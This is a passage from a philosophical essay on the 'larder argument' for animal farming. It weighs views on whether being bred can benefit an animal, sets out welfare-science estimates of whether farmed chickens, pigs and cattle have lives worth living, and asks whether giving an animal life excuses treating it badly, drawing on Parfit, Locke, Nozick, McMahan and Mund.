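Parfit argued more cautiously, in Appendix G of *Reasons and Persons*, that causing someone to exist can benefit them. He thought that a life can be good for the person who lives it, so causing it can be good for that person even if we don't claim that never existing would have been worse for them. Someone who holds this view can accept everything in Broome's argument and deny only that every benefit has to be comparative. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Parfit could have gone further, because he also observed that we can refer to an existing person when we describe a world in which that person never exists.

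Bykvist answers the objection that a real benefit must leave someone better off by pointing to cases we already recognise among people who exist. If I have to cause you severe pain and I choose the least severe pain available, I still harm you, even though you would not have been better off if I had acted differently. If I give you an intense pleasure when my only alternative was to give you a more intense one, the pleasure is still good for you, even though it makes you no better off than you would otherwise have been.

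These examples do not quite match the pig's case, because you exist in every alternative and we can say how you would have fared. But they do show that something can be good for you without being better for you than the alternative. The pig's food, company and sleep are good for it while it has them, and it has them partly because the farmer bred it. Whether that counts as a benefit depends partly on what we mean by the word.

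McMahan, who holds the same view about animals, draws a distinction that limits what follows from it. In *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* (2015), he separates two kinds of moral weight that the good things in a possible life might have. They have "reason-giving weight" if they give us a reason to create the animal, and "offsetting weight" if they can make up for the bad things in the same life. The common view that we have no reason to create happy beings denies only that these good things have reason-giving weight.

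McMahan argues that the happiness in a life must be able to offset the suffering in it. Otherwise, since almost every life contains some suffering, there would be a moral presumption against creating anyone, even someone whose life would be well worth living. In our pig's case, the +60 can offset the −45, so the −45 does not by itself make it wrong to breed the pig. But this does not show that the farmer had any reason, for the pig's sake, to breed it.

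### Višak and Bramble on creating animals

Some critics of farming think even Parfit's position concedes too much. In *Killing Happy Animals*, Višak (2013) examines the claim that animal-friendly farming gives animals a pleasant life "which seems better than not existing at all". She argues that anyone who accepts the usual defences of such farming must, to be coherent, also accept commitments that most of us would refuse. According to Heikkinen, she holds that bringing an animal into existence can neither benefit nor harm it.

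Višak argues against the utilitarian form of the larder argument, which holds that the good life of a new pig makes up for the death of the old one. Utilitarians who count the welfare of every possible being have to consider the new pig's life. Višak prefers a version of utilitarianism that counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On this version, a farmer who is about to slaughter one pig and breed another must count the pleasant months the first pig would lose, but cannot offset that loss with the pleasures of a second pig whose existence depends on the slaughter.

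Bramble (2016), in *The Case Against Meat*, uses a similar point against Leslie Stephen's remark about the pig and the demand for bacon. He argues that a being can be better off in one situation than in another only if it has a level of wellbeing in both. He rejects the reply that non-existent beings can fare well or badly, as Cinderella did before she met her fairy godmother. Saying that Cinderella was badly off, he argues, means only that if there had been such a woman, she would have been badly off.

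If existence cannot be good for an animal, it seems that it cannot be bad for one either, so critics of farming must explain how farming can be bad for animals. Bramble says that it is bad because of how farmers treat animals once they exist. A farmer who keeps our pig at +15 gives it a worse life than it might have had. Bramble thinks this applies even on a free-range farm that kills painlessly, because the animals would be better off living longer there. He accepts that farming would not be bad for animals if it let them live into old age.

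### A life of unrelieved agony

The strongest objection to the view that being created can never be good or bad for anyone comes from very bad lives. Imagine a pig with a painful genetic condition that no treatment can relieve. It suffers from its first moment of awareness until it dies, and nothing good ever happens to it. This life seems bad for the pig, even though the pig would otherwise not have existed.

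Singer gives a human case of the same kind, in which a couple conceive a child doomed to suffer. This case made him less sure of his view in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* that it is nonsense to speak of benefiting a non-existent being.

| View | Pig with a life of +15 | Pig in unrelieved agony |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | No better off than if it had never lived | No worse off than if it had never lived, but the world is worse |
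| Parfit, McMahan and Bykvist | Its life is good for it, but not better than never existing | Its life is bad for it, but not worse than never existing |
| Roberts | Better off by 15 | Worse off than at zero |
| Arrhenius and Rabinowicz | Existing is better for it, but if it had never lived, that would not have been worse for it | Existing is worse for it, but if it had never lived, that would not have been better for it |
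| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | Existing is better for it, and never living would have been worse for it | Existing is worse for it, and never living would have been better for it |
| Višak | Breeding it neither benefits nor harms it | Breeding it neither benefits nor harms it |
| Bramble | Breeding it does not benefit it, but poor treatment harms it | Breeding it does not harm it, and no better treatment was possible |

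The case is hardest for the last two views. Bramble explains the badness of farming by the better life the same animal could have had, but this pig could not have had a better life. Višak can say that the pig's suffering matters as soon as the pig exists, which would give its owner a strong reason to end its life quickly. That still seems too late, since a breeder who foresaw the agony should plainly not breed the animal. For this reason, Heikkinen finds Višak's view very difficult to defend, and he thinks her attempt to reconcile it with our judgements about such cases fails.

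Noncomparative views handle the agony more easily, but they also have an odd consequence. In *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, Mund hesitates to accept McMahan's position because it implies that a creature in excruciating pain throughout its existence is no worse off than if it had never existed. McMahan accepts this implication. He cannot strictly say, as Gill did of animals on factory farms, that it would be better for them never to have been born, but he can still say that such a life is terrible for the creature and that this is a reason not to create it.

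Salt's objection is harder to apply to the pig's agony, for the reason Singer gave. Anyone who accepts that this pig's life is bad for it, but denies that a pleasant life can be good for the animal living it, needs a reason to treat pain and pleasure differently.

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Why it is better never to come into existence* that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to experience it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, not breeding our pig avoids its pain (−45), which is good, and forgoes its pleasure (+60), which is not bad, so existence has no net advantage for the pig however pleasant its life. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* explains that Benatar uses the same asymmetry against the objection that non-existence is not a state anyone can be in. A standard reply is that the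 absence of pain cannot be good for the pig if there is no pig. We can say that not breeding the pig prevents something bad, as in Bykvist's comparison with a vaccine, but in the same sense it also prevents something good.

### The weaker premise

Defenders of the larder argument may not need to settle whether existence can benefit an animal. Heikkinen, who ultimately rejects the argument, thinks its best version relies only on the weaker claim that existing is not worse for the animal than never existing. If that is true, the animal has no complaint against being created. Even someone persuaded by Višak can accept this claim about our pig, because if breeding an animal can neither benefit nor harm it, then breeding it does not make it worse off.

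Salt's claim that existence and non-existence cannot be compared also makes it hard for him to say that any farmed animal is worse off for having been bred. The claim lets him deny that the farmer has done the pig a favour, which is enough to answer Stephen and Thompson, but it does not show that breeding the pig was wrong.

However, if no comparison is possible, the weaker premise also applies to the pig in unrelieved agony, which is "not worse off" than if it had never existed. A defender who required nothing more would have to excuse breeding it. Mund makes this point about a related principle, which permits an act if no alternative would have given the individual greater wellbeing. If the only alternative is never to create the individual, and non-existence has no level of wellbeing, this principle permits creating even an individual whose life will be unavoidably miserable. He therefore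 also requires that the life be worth living.

Heikkinen can exclude the agonised pig more directly, because he thinks a life can be so bad that it would be better not to exist. But a defender who agrees with Broome or McMahan needs Mund's extra requirement, and has to apply it by weighing the good and bad within the animal's own life, which requires no theory of non-existence. For a real pig, the balance depends on how much room it has, how often it is ill or afraid, and how it dies.

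## Do farmed animals in fact have lives worth living?

Most farmed land animals are chickens, so whether a typical farmed life is worth living depends mainly on them. The estimates below come from *Factory farming*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, and leave out fish, sheep and other poultry.

| Animal | Alive at any one time | Slaughtered each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 24 billion, including 10 billion meat chickens and 7–10 billion laying hens | 72–77 billion, including 69 billion for meat |
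| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | 0.3 billion |

More than 200 meat chickens go to slaughter for every cow or steer. The gap is smaller among animals alive at any one time, because meat chickens live for about six weeks and cattle usually live for more than a year. But the larder argument is about whole lives, so a chicken's six weeks count as one life, just as a steer's longer life does.

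Most of these birds live in intensive systems. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates how long animals spend in pain, most laying hens in 2021 still spent their entire lives in cages, each with less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. Even in Britain, only a fraction of chicken meat comes from farms with higher welfare standards, according to the Royal Veterinary College's *New research from the RVC reveals differing views on improving UK broiler welfare* (a "broiler" is a chicken raised for meat). Scruton's cattle and sheep on English pastures are therefore far from typical.

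### How could anyone tell?

The most direct method is to add up the good and bad states in an animal's life, weighting each by its duration and intensity. But nobody can tell precisely from a chicken's behaviour how intense its pain is, and researchers have studied pain much more closely than pleasure. Even with perfect records, someone would still have to decide how many hours of mild comfort make up for a minute of agony.

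Researchers use preference tests to learn what an animal values, by offering it a choice or making it work for something it wants. Hens will push as hard on a heavy door to reach a nest as to reach food after hours without any. This shows how much a hen wants a nest compared with food, but not whether a life without a nest is worth living, and no test can offer her non-existence as an option. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, who work on the Welfare Footprint method, point out that her choices may also be poor guides to her long-term interests.

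Another approach is to ask experts to score welfare. For *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), a panel of 13 independent animal scientists scored British farm policies from 0 (extreme suffering) to 100 (the best achievable welfare). This scale is sensible for comparing policies, but it doesn't mark the point at which a life becomes worth living, so a flock with a score of 40 could be on either side of it. People generally agree more easily on rankings than on where that point lies. Researchers who scored 74 British pig farming systems in several ways found broadly the same best and worst farms with each method, but this doesn't show whether pigs on any of these farms had lives worth living.

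One way to ask whether an animal's life is above the zero point is to ask whether an informed guardian, like the angel that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagined, would choose that life for the animal over no life at all. In *Still Against Veganism*, published in Daily Philosophy, the philosopher Christopher Belshaw similarly asks readers whether they would prefer a short good life with a painless death or no life. He concedes that the question may be unfair, partly because painless deaths may be very rare and partly because no animal can think that its pleasures are worth the pain. The guardian would also need some way to weigh agony against comfort, so the thought experiment clarifies the question but doesn't supply the information needed to answer it.

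### The British scale and Norwood's scores

In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed sorting animals' lives into three levels: a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. *Is a life worth living a concept worth having* traces the idea to Stephen Clarke and Michael Reiss. The idea is easy to understand and can guide action, since a farmer who learns that an animal's life is not worth living has an obvious reason to change something.

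ALAW's *The Farm Animal Welfare Council FAWC* (2023), from a British animal-law group, describes the council's report as a review of policy since 1965 with a strategy for the following 20 years. UFAW's *Recent Reports and Comments* gives the main aim as a life worth living for every farm animal and a good life for a growing number. This aim suggests the council did not think every farm animal already had a life worth living. The three levels come with no way of measuring which one a particular herd belongs to. Wemelsfelder (2022) considers even the "good life" relatively under-developed as a scientific concept, and finds that farmers tend to rely on familiar signs such as good feed, housing and health.

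Two American agricultural economists, Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, went further in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011) and scored the lives of particular kinds of animal. The scores were Norwood's and ran from −10 to 10, with negative scores for animals that would be better off dead. Knutsson (2013) reproduced them in an exchange of emails with Norwood. They are for conventional American farms unless otherwise marked in the table.

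| Product | Animal raised for the product | Breeding animal |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | 8 |
| Milk | 4 | Not relevant |
| Chicken meat | 3 | −4 |
| Pork | −2 | −7 |
| Pork from pigs with shelter and pasture | 4 | 4 |
| Eggs from caged hens | −8 | 3 |
| Eggs from cage-free hens | 2 | 3 |
| Veal | −8 | Not relevant |

If Norwood was right that meat chickens have lives worth living, then most farmed land animals do, because most are meat chickens. However, he told Knutsson that his scores were "little more than judgment calls". He had concentrated on what he thought animals felt over their whole lives, so slaughter probably made little or no difference to the scores. Transport also made little difference, although he had never been impressed by how any livestock industry handled it. Knutsson objected that transport and slaughter make up a larger share of a chicken's life than of a steer's,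 because the chicken lives for only a month or two. Norwood said he had tried to allow for this but could not say by how much.

Another of his answers suggests that the scores measured more than welfare. Egg producers kill male chicks soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs. Norwood said this would count against eggs even if the chicks felt no pain, though he couldn't explain exactly why. He may be right as a judgement about the egg industry, but this doesn't help us decide whether the surviving hens have lives worth living, because a painless death just after hatching adds no suffering to anyone's life.

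### Counting hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute tries to replace overall impressions with estimates of time. Its researchers use "pain" for any unpleasant state, including hunger, fear and frustration, and sort it into four levels:

- Annoying pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and still enjoy things.
- Hurtful pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It can still eat and forage, but is unlikely to play or dustbathe.
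- Disabling pain is continuously distressing and prevents all enjoyment.
- Excruciating pain is normally intolerable even for a few seconds, as when an animal is scalded.

For each problem, such as a broken bone, the researchers estimate how long it lasts, how much of that time the animal spends at each level of pain and what share of animals it affects. If a condition causes ten hours of disabling pain and affects 70 per cent of a flock, it adds seven hours to the average bird's total.

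For laying hens, the institute compared cages with aviaries, which are indoor systems where hens can move about, perch and use nests. *Improving hen welfare* reports that a hen in an aviary spends 275 fewer hours in disabling pain than a caged hen, a fall of 64 per cent, and 2,314 fewer hours in hurtful pain, a fall of 57 per cent. These figures imply that a caged hen spends about 430 hours in disabling pain and 4,060 in hurtful pain, compared with about 155 and 1,750 for a hen in an aviary.

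With annoying pain included, the caged hen's total time in pain exceeds 11,000 hours, about twice as long as she is awake during her laying life, because the researchers count an hour with two sources of pain as two hours. In *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*, Schuck-Paim and Alonso accept that the totals can mislead, since severe pain probably crowds out milder pain and an animal has limited attention. They would like to estimate how much time is left for enjoyment, but they would need a list of everything that hurts the animal and better evidence about how much attention each kind of pain takes up.

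The totals also depend heavily on how the researchers classify each problem. About 324 of the caged hen's 430 hours of disabling pain come from having nowhere to nest. Hens pace when they have no nest and work hard to reach one, so they clearly want one badly. But disabling pain by definition prevents all enjoyment, and it is less clear that this frustration does. If it belongs one level down, as hurtful pain, most of the aviary's advantage in disabling pain disappears, though a large advantage in hurtful pain remains.

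*The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* found that cages had the lowest death rates of the British systems it compared, an advantage that the pain totals can obscure. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *News and updates* page, however, mortality is not inherently higher without cages and falls as farmers gain experience. In any case, a low death rate would not show that hens have good lives, because a hen can have a bad life without dying early.

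In *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, William McAuliffe of the think tank Rethink Priorities tested how much the estimated hours of pain depend on who makes the estimate. He asked three animal welfare scientists to redo four of the institute's chicken estimates from the same literature. Their ranges often overlapped by less than half, which suggests that the scientists were too confident about how long the problems lasted and how common they were. They agreed more about brief, severe injuries than about chronic problems. The institute's figures were mostly lower than the scientists', so there was little sign that it had exaggerated the pain. With three scientists and four problems, the test gives only a rough idea of the method's reliability.

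The institute's *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, a forthcoming book by more than 60 scientists, will cover 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter, including those of breeding birds and male chicks. Researchers have also applied the method to rainbow trout. Their study, published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2025, covered four stages of suffocation in air, from alarm to loss of consciousness. It left out handling and ice before slaughter, as well as the months on the farm, so it shows that trout die badly but can't establish whether their lives were worth living.

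Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (2026) estimates how many days of suffering and how many animal lives each serving of food involves in the United States and Britain. Shoppers can use the results to compare eggs with beef, but a count of suffering alone cannot show whether anything good in the animal's life made up for it.

### One chicken's life under three sets of weights

A fast-growing meat chicken reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days, while a slower-growing breed takes about 56. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* reports that the slower-growing birds spend less time suffering, even though they live longer. Fast growth puts weight on a bird before its bones can support it, and the resulting lameness is the average meat chicken's most serious problem. Slower-growing birds go lame less often and later in life.

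The institute estimates that the slower breed, together with better housing, spares each bird 25 seconds of excruciating pain (a 78 per cent reduction), 33 hours of disabling pain (66 per cent) and 79 hours of hurtful pain (24 per cent). Annoying pain rises by about 15 hours, or 5 per cent. The totals below are calculated from these figures, with waking time set at 17 hours a day, as in Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*.

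| | Fast-growing, 42 days | Slower-growing, 56 days |
|---|---|---|
| Excruciating pain | 32 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Disabling pain | 50 hours | 17 hours |
| Hurtful pain | 330 hours | 250 hours |
| Annoying pain | 300 hours | 315 hours |
| Time awake | 714 hours | 952 hours |

These estimates are rough. Disabling pain could fall by 13 to 53 hours, while hurtful pain could fall by as much as 260 hours or rise by as much as 99. An August 2025 commentary in *Nature Food* used the same method. According to Sentient Media, it estimated that 15 to 100 hours of suffering could be prevented per bird for about a dollar more per kilogram of meat.

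Nobody has measured the birds' pleasures in the same detail. If we generously count every waking hour without hurtful or worse pain as a contented hour worth +1, even when the bird has a mild ache, the fast-growing bird has 334 contented hours and the slower-growing bird has 685. Whether each life is worth living then depends on how many points we subtract for an hour of each kind of pain.

| Weights | Hurtful hour | Disabling hour | Excruciating hour | Fast-growing bird | Slower-growing bird |
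|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −0.2 | −1 | −10 | +220 | +620 |
| Middle | −1 | −5 | −50 | −250 | +350 |
| Heavy | −1 | −100 | −100,000 | −5,900 | −1,500 |

With light weights on pain, both birds have lives worth living. With the middle weights only the slower-growing bird does, and with heavy weights neither does. The slower-growing bird's score would reach zero if an hour of disabling pain counted about 25 times as much as an hour of contentment.

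The ratios between the kinds of pain come from a hypothetical example by Schuck-Paim and colleagues, in which disabling pain is 5 to 100 times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain is 10 to 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. The light and middle rows use the lowest ratios, and the heavy row uses the highest. The light and middle rows differ only in how much a contented hour is worth.

The light weights are hard to believe, because they let an hour of contentment cancel an hour of continuous distress. Evidence from people also suggests that severe pain is much worse than its place on a scale implies. Women in labour, or soon after it, preferred 18 hours of pain rated 1 out of 10 to two hours rated 9. In another study, patients' ratings implied that the worst of seven levels of pain was about 94 times as bad as the mildest for people with cancer, and about 500 times for people recovering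 from surgery. But these studies compare pains only with each other, so they don't show how much pleasure it takes to make up for pain, even in people, and a chicken may weigh the two differently. Schuck-Paim and colleagues prefer to report the four categories separately, because the uncertainty about the weights is orders of magnitude greater than the uncertainty about how long pain lasts or how many animals it affects.

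Our World in Data explains that the fast-growing bird's total includes the hunger of breeding birds, which farmers feed very little because birds that grow this fast would otherwise become obese and often die before they could reproduce. A breeding hen of a fast-growing strain spends at least 2,000 hours in disabling hunger. Spread over about 140 chicks, this adds roughly 14 hours to each chick's total. These hours matter for judging the chicken industry, but they aren't part of the chick's life. Without them, the fast-growing bird's score under the middle weights rises from −250 to about −160. The breeding hen's own life looks much worse, and Norwood gave it a negative score because of this hunger.

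Double counting could also make the bird's life look worse than it is. If about 120 of its 330 hurtful hours overlapped with other hurtful hours, its score under the middle weights would rise to about zero. But the institute left out infections, muscle disorders and the sores birds get from dirty litter, which are all more common in fast-growing birds. I think a typical fast-growing chicken's life is probably not worth living, but the estimates aren't precise enough to settle it.

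The slower-growing bird's life is harder to judge. Welfare Footprint Institute researchers had no published figures on how common each degree of lameness is among these birds on commercial farms, so they relied on experimental trials. In McAuliffe's test, the institute also estimated much less heat stress for these birds than the other scientists did, and used milder categories.

Some lives are also much worse than the average. A small number of meat chickens die of ascites, a build-up of fluid that often follows heart failure, and spend nearly 40 minutes in excruciating pain. With the heavy weights, those minutes alone would take more than 60,000 points off such a bird's total.

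### Well-run pasture farms

Defenders have a much better case on farms where animals live outdoors most of their lives. Belshaw describes farms near his home where animals have ample space, company of their own kind, suitable food and health care. He thinks they live better than wild animals, whose lives are mostly shorter and harder, and better than pets, whose owners often leave them alone or keep them alive too long. Norwood's scores also support the defenders here. He gave beef cattle 6 and their mothers 8, and he raised his score for pigs from −2 to 4 if they had shelter and pasture.

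Even good farms use practices that cause animals pain or distress. Many farmers castrate male piglets, calves and lambs, often without pain relief. Dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers within hours or days of birth. Beef calves generally stay with their mothers for months, but cows and calves often call for each other for days after farmers separate them. The journey to slaughter exposes animals to unfamiliar animals, rough handling and sometimes heat or thirst.

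These harms take up a small part of a long life. Suppose a steer lives for 18 months, or about 9,000 waking hours. It spends 30 of those hours in disabling pain from castration, separation and transport, and is contented for the rest. Its life scores about +8,800 with the middle weights from the chicken example and about +6,000 with the heavy weights. If stunning then fails at slaughter and the steer spends five minutes in excruciating pain, its score with the heavy weights falls to about −2,400. So the case for pasture farming can depend on the last few minutes of life if we think agony is bad enough. These numbers are invented, and no real steer is contented for all its other hours.

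The example may also understate the harm of early injuries. Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that severe pain early in life can have lasting effects, including greater sensitivity to later pain. A farmer who castrates a calf without pain relief may therefore cause suffering beyond the hours of obvious distress.

Browning and Veit argue in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* (2020) that suffering in transport and slaughter is worse because it comes at the end of life, when nothing good can follow to make up for it. Many people think that a human life that ends badly has gone worse than one with the same troubles at the start. It is less clear that this applies to a steer, which presumably has no view of its life as a whole. A simple sum of good and bad hours includes the pain of slaughter but gives it no extra weight for coming last.

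Good pasture farms probably give many of their animals lives worth living, unless even brief agony outweighs almost any amount of contentment. But one animal having a life worth living doesn't mean that every animal the farm needs has one. A dairy cow has to give birth to produce milk, and some of her calves are raised for veal. Norwood gave the cow a score of 4 and the veal calf −8.

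## Does giving an animal life entitle the giver to treat it badly afterwards?

Suppose a farm does give its animals lives worth living, and being born to such a life is a benefit. The farmer has then benefited the example pig, whose life comes to +15. But he could have given the same pig a life of +40 by spending more on space, straw and a vet. The question is whether benefiting the pig by breeding it excuses him for keeping it badly.

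Once a pig is alive, the farmer can no longer choose whether it ever exists. He cannot defend keeping it on a bare concrete floor by saying that it would otherwise not have existed, because the alternative now is to give the same pig straw.

Even if birth was an enormous benefit, that doesn't help justify worse treatment, because the pig keeps the benefit whether or not the farmer buys straw. If we valued birth at 1,000 on top of everything else in the pig's life, the farmer would be choosing between totals of 1,015 and 1,040, and the pig would still lose 25 from the worse treatment.

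A defender therefore needs another reason why the earlier benefit matters. Perhaps whoever gives a life acquires a right over it. Political writers in the seventeenth century argued about whether parents acquire such a right over their children.

### Fathers and children

The English royalist Sir Robert Filmer argued that kings do not get their power from the people. In *Patriarcha*, written in about 1640, he traced royal power to Adam's authority over his children and held that a father governs his family "by no other law than by his own will". In another passage, which his opponent John Locke quotes, Filmer says that a man "by his very birth" becomes the subject of whoever begets him.

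Filmer did set a limit, adding in *Patriarcha* that the law of nature obliges every father to do his best to preserve his family. Under his theory, a father's rule can be unjust even though his children have no legal remedy against it. A farmer who borrowed this theory could tell other people not to interfere with how he kept his pigs, but he could not conclude from it that he kept them well enough.

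Locke replied in the *First Treatise of Government* (1689). In the chapter *Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*, he complains that Filmer never explains why begetting a child should give anyone such power. He supplies a reason he has heard others give, that fathers have power over their children's lives "because they give them life and being". This is the fourth premise of the larder argument, applied to people.

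Locke first replies that someone who gives another person something "has not always thereby a right to take it away again". He spends much longer denying that parents give life at all. He argues that no father could list the parts of his child's body and explain their uses, or repair them when they fail, so the real maker must be God. Locke concedes that anyone who could frame a living creature and put life into it "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", where "pretence" means a claim. He had a particular reason to deny that parents are makers. As *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* explains, his theory of property gives a thing to whoever creates it or first uses it, which seems to make parents the owners of their children.

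A farmer who inseminates a sow does not make a pig in Locke's sense, any more than a father makes a child. Locke also argues that fathers seldom intend to beget children, because they are thinking only of their present appetite. That argument doesn't apply to farmers, who breed animals deliberately and choose the parents for the traits they want in the young. Readers who do not share Locke's theology can rely mainly on his first reply, which applies to pigs as well as to children.

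Filmer had also appealed to custom, saying that in ancient times men commonly sold and castrated their children. Locke answers that if custom proved a right, Filmer could have found a better example in Peru. He quotes the chronicler Garcilaso de la Vega, who reported that some people there had children by women they captured in war, fed the children well until they were about thirteen, and then butchered and ate them. They reportedly ate the mothers too, once they were past childbearing. Salt later used an old report of the same practice.

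Locke uses this story against the argument from custom, but it also counts against the argument from giving life. In Garcilaso's account, the children owed their existence to their fathers and were fed well for years. The report may be false or exaggerated, but that doesn't affect the moral point, since hardly anyone would say that fathers who did this had a right to do it.

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that because parents bring a child into the world on their own initiative and without its consent, they owe it to the child to make it content with its condition, as far as they can. Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, interprets this as a duty to compensate the child, because parents who create a person also create that person's need for happiness.

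Kant would not have applied this to pigs, because he was writing about free and rational beings and thought that we have no direct duties to animals. But the reason Puls finds in Kant does not obviously depend on rationality. A farmer who breeds a pig also causes its hunger, fear and need for company, and a penned pig can meet few of those needs by itself.

### Nozick's extra child and McMahan's credit

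The American philosopher Robert Nozick discusses the larder argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a passage reprinted in *Constraints and Animals*. He asks whether, if people lost their taste for meat, those who cared about animals would have to force themselves to keep eating it. He then imagines a society in which overpopulation has led every couple to accept a limit on how many children they have. One couple has reached the limit and proposes to have another child, whom they will kill at three, perhaps to eat. They point out that the child will not exist unless others allow the plan, and that three years of life are surely better than none.

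Nozick replies that once a person exists, others may not treat that person however they like, even if the person's life remains good on balance. The person's claims bind everyone, including parents "whose purpose in creating him was to violate those claims". He is more tentative about animals, saying only that they "may" have claims to certain treatment and that these may carry less weight than ours. But if a pig does have a claim to straw, for example, a farmer cannot dismiss that claim on the grounds that he bred the pig intending to keep it on bare concrete.

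Adrian Kreutz gives a similar example involving animals in *No, We Don't Owe It To The Animals to Eat Them*, a reply to the philosopher Nick Zangwill's argument that we owe it to animals to eat them. Kreutz imagines someone who breeds puppies to burn instead of firewood. The puppies have good lives until their owner pushes them into the furnace. The owner planned this from the start, but that does not make it any more acceptable.

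McMahan argues that whatever good farming has done an animal cannot be "cited as credit from which the killing can now be debited". He also rejects the defence that the farmer is only taking back what he gave, because parents could then say the same about killing their children.

McMahan also imagines a society that allows extra people to be born on the condition that doctors will painlessly kill them at fifty and transplant their organs into people under thirty. The extra people have good lives and would not have existed without the scheme, and the recipients gain more than the extra people lose. The scheme is still clearly wrong. He thinks this is because persons have rights against such treatment, and he doubts that animals have the same rights. He says most of us would accept painlessly killing one chimpanzee if its organs could save two five-year-old children, but would not accept killing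 a third child to save them.

His case against humane meat therefore rests on comparing interests at the moment of slaughter. If one animal provides a meal for each of twenty people, their interest is only the extra enjoyment, for a few minutes each, of eating meat rather than a dinner made from plants. The animal's interest is in several more years of meals and other pleasures. McMahan thinks the animal's interest is clearly greater, even after a heavy discount for its weaker psychological connection to its own future. Lomasky, who thinks that meat contributes a great deal to a good human life, would give the human interest more weight. But the farmer's past favour to the animal counts on neither side, because it gives nobody anything to gain or lose from the killing.

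A defender may object that McMahan has singled out the worst moment of a practice that is, as a whole, good for the animal. McMahan answers with an example from nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country is justified in threatening to annihilate an enemy to prevent a nuclear attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, it would still be wrong to annihilate its population for no purpose. McMahan concludes that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it at the time. The comparison with farming is imperfect, because retaliation would achieve nothing, whereas slaughter brings in money and allows the farmer to breed more animals. But those reasons concern future benefits, not the fact that the farmer gave the animal life.

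### The principle that would have to connect the facts

In *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter*, Mund agrees with McMahan's conclusion but thinks McMahan reaches it too quickly, because showing that the animal's origin is irrelevant requires considering the principles that might make it relevant. McMahan's banking metaphor suggests the principle that we may harm someone if we have already given them a greater benefit. This is easy to reject, since it would allow me to rob a stranger whose life I had once saved, but a defender may have a better principle. A defender could also restrict the principle to beings without rights, so that examples about children and organ donors would not apply. Mund believes that farm animals have rights, but he looks for objections that would work even if they did not.

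Under the more promising principle, an act is excusable if it is the best available for the individual it affects, that individual has a life worth living, and the act wrongs nobody else. Amputating a patient's leg to save her life meets all these conditions, although losing a leg is very bad for her.

Mund uses the case of a landlord to explain why the act has to be the best one available. The landlord refuses to repair dangerous conditions in a building whose tenants would otherwise be homeless. He would stop renting to them sooner than pay for the repairs, so they are better off than they would be if he did that. But he could also make the repairs and keep renting to them, which would be better for them still, so the principle does not excuse him.

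The farmer who keeps our pig at +15 is in the same position. Even if the pig is better off than if it had never lived, he could have given it 25 more, and the principle does not excuse an act when the agent could have done better for the same individual.

Mund adapts a harder case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A man called Angry Alastair is furious with you and has resolved either to slap you now or to stab you tomorrow. He could refrain from both, but if he does not slap you today, he will choose to stab you tomorrow. He slaps you. Because he would otherwise have stabbed you, the slap was the best thing he could do for you at that moment, so the principle as it stands excuses him. But he should obviously have done neither.

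Mund therefore adds that the act must still be the best available if we assume the agent will meet all the obligations to that individual that he can. This prevents people from making a harmful act permissible by being ready to do something worse. For example, Alastair has an obligation not to stab you. If we assume he will meet it, not slapping you is better for you than slapping you, so his excuse fails.

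### Frank, Connie and the duty of care

Mund applies the amended principle to Frank, a farmer who breeds a hen called Connie because a customer has ordered more chicken. She spends a pleasant year on his farm before he painlessly slaughters her. If he had kept caring for her, she would have had five more pleasant years.

The principle excuses Frank for breeding Connie, because no other choice would have given her any life. It does not excuse him for killing her if he would otherwise have kept her, because sparing her would have been better for her. Similarly, breeding our pig may be excusable even if the farmer later neglects it, but the neglect is a separate act that needs its own excuse.

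Suppose Frank will stop feeding Connie if he does not kill her, and she will then starve or a fox will catch her. A painless death is then better for her than what Frank would otherwise do. McMahan considers the same defence. Farm animals mostly cannot survive in the wild, and even committed animal-rights activists usually accept painless killing for domesticated animals that nobody can house. If we may kill the animals, it is hard to see why we should not eat them.

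Both philosophers reply that Frank may not abandon Connie. McMahan argues that anyone who causes a vulnerable and dependent creature to exist arguably takes on duties to care for it. Mund turns this into the principle that someone who knowingly creates a being that matters morally and will need care must provide for its basic needs until it dies or someone else takes over. This explains why parents must look after the children they chose to have, and why dog breeders must keep their puppies or find homes for them. If Frank has this duty, his plan to let Connie starve is like Alastair's plan to stab you, and it cannot make killing her permissible.

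McMahan makes a similar point about factory farms in *Eating meat* (2019). He rejects the argument that slaughter does these animals no harm because it spares them further misery. One could defend the Nazis' gassing of camp prisoners in the same way, he says, since the prisoners' lives in the camps were not worth living. He argues that death should instead be compared with the life the victims would have had if their keepers had treated them permissibly.

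The same correction applies to Lomasky's remark that the usual alternative to veal for a male dairy calf is immediate slaughter. This is a fair description of what dairy farmers do with calves they don't want. But the farmer, or the industry, decides on both alternatives, so the fact that one is an early death does little to justify raising the calf for veal.

### How much does a breeder owe?

A duty of care must have limits. Mund accepts that Frank would probably not have to keep Connie alive if doing so meant going malnourished and dying decades early, or leaving his child's debilitating illness untreated. At the other extreme, if an animal sanctuary would take her for a nominal fee, Frank ought to pay it unless he is living in poverty. It is harder to say how much sacrifice the duty requires between these two cases.

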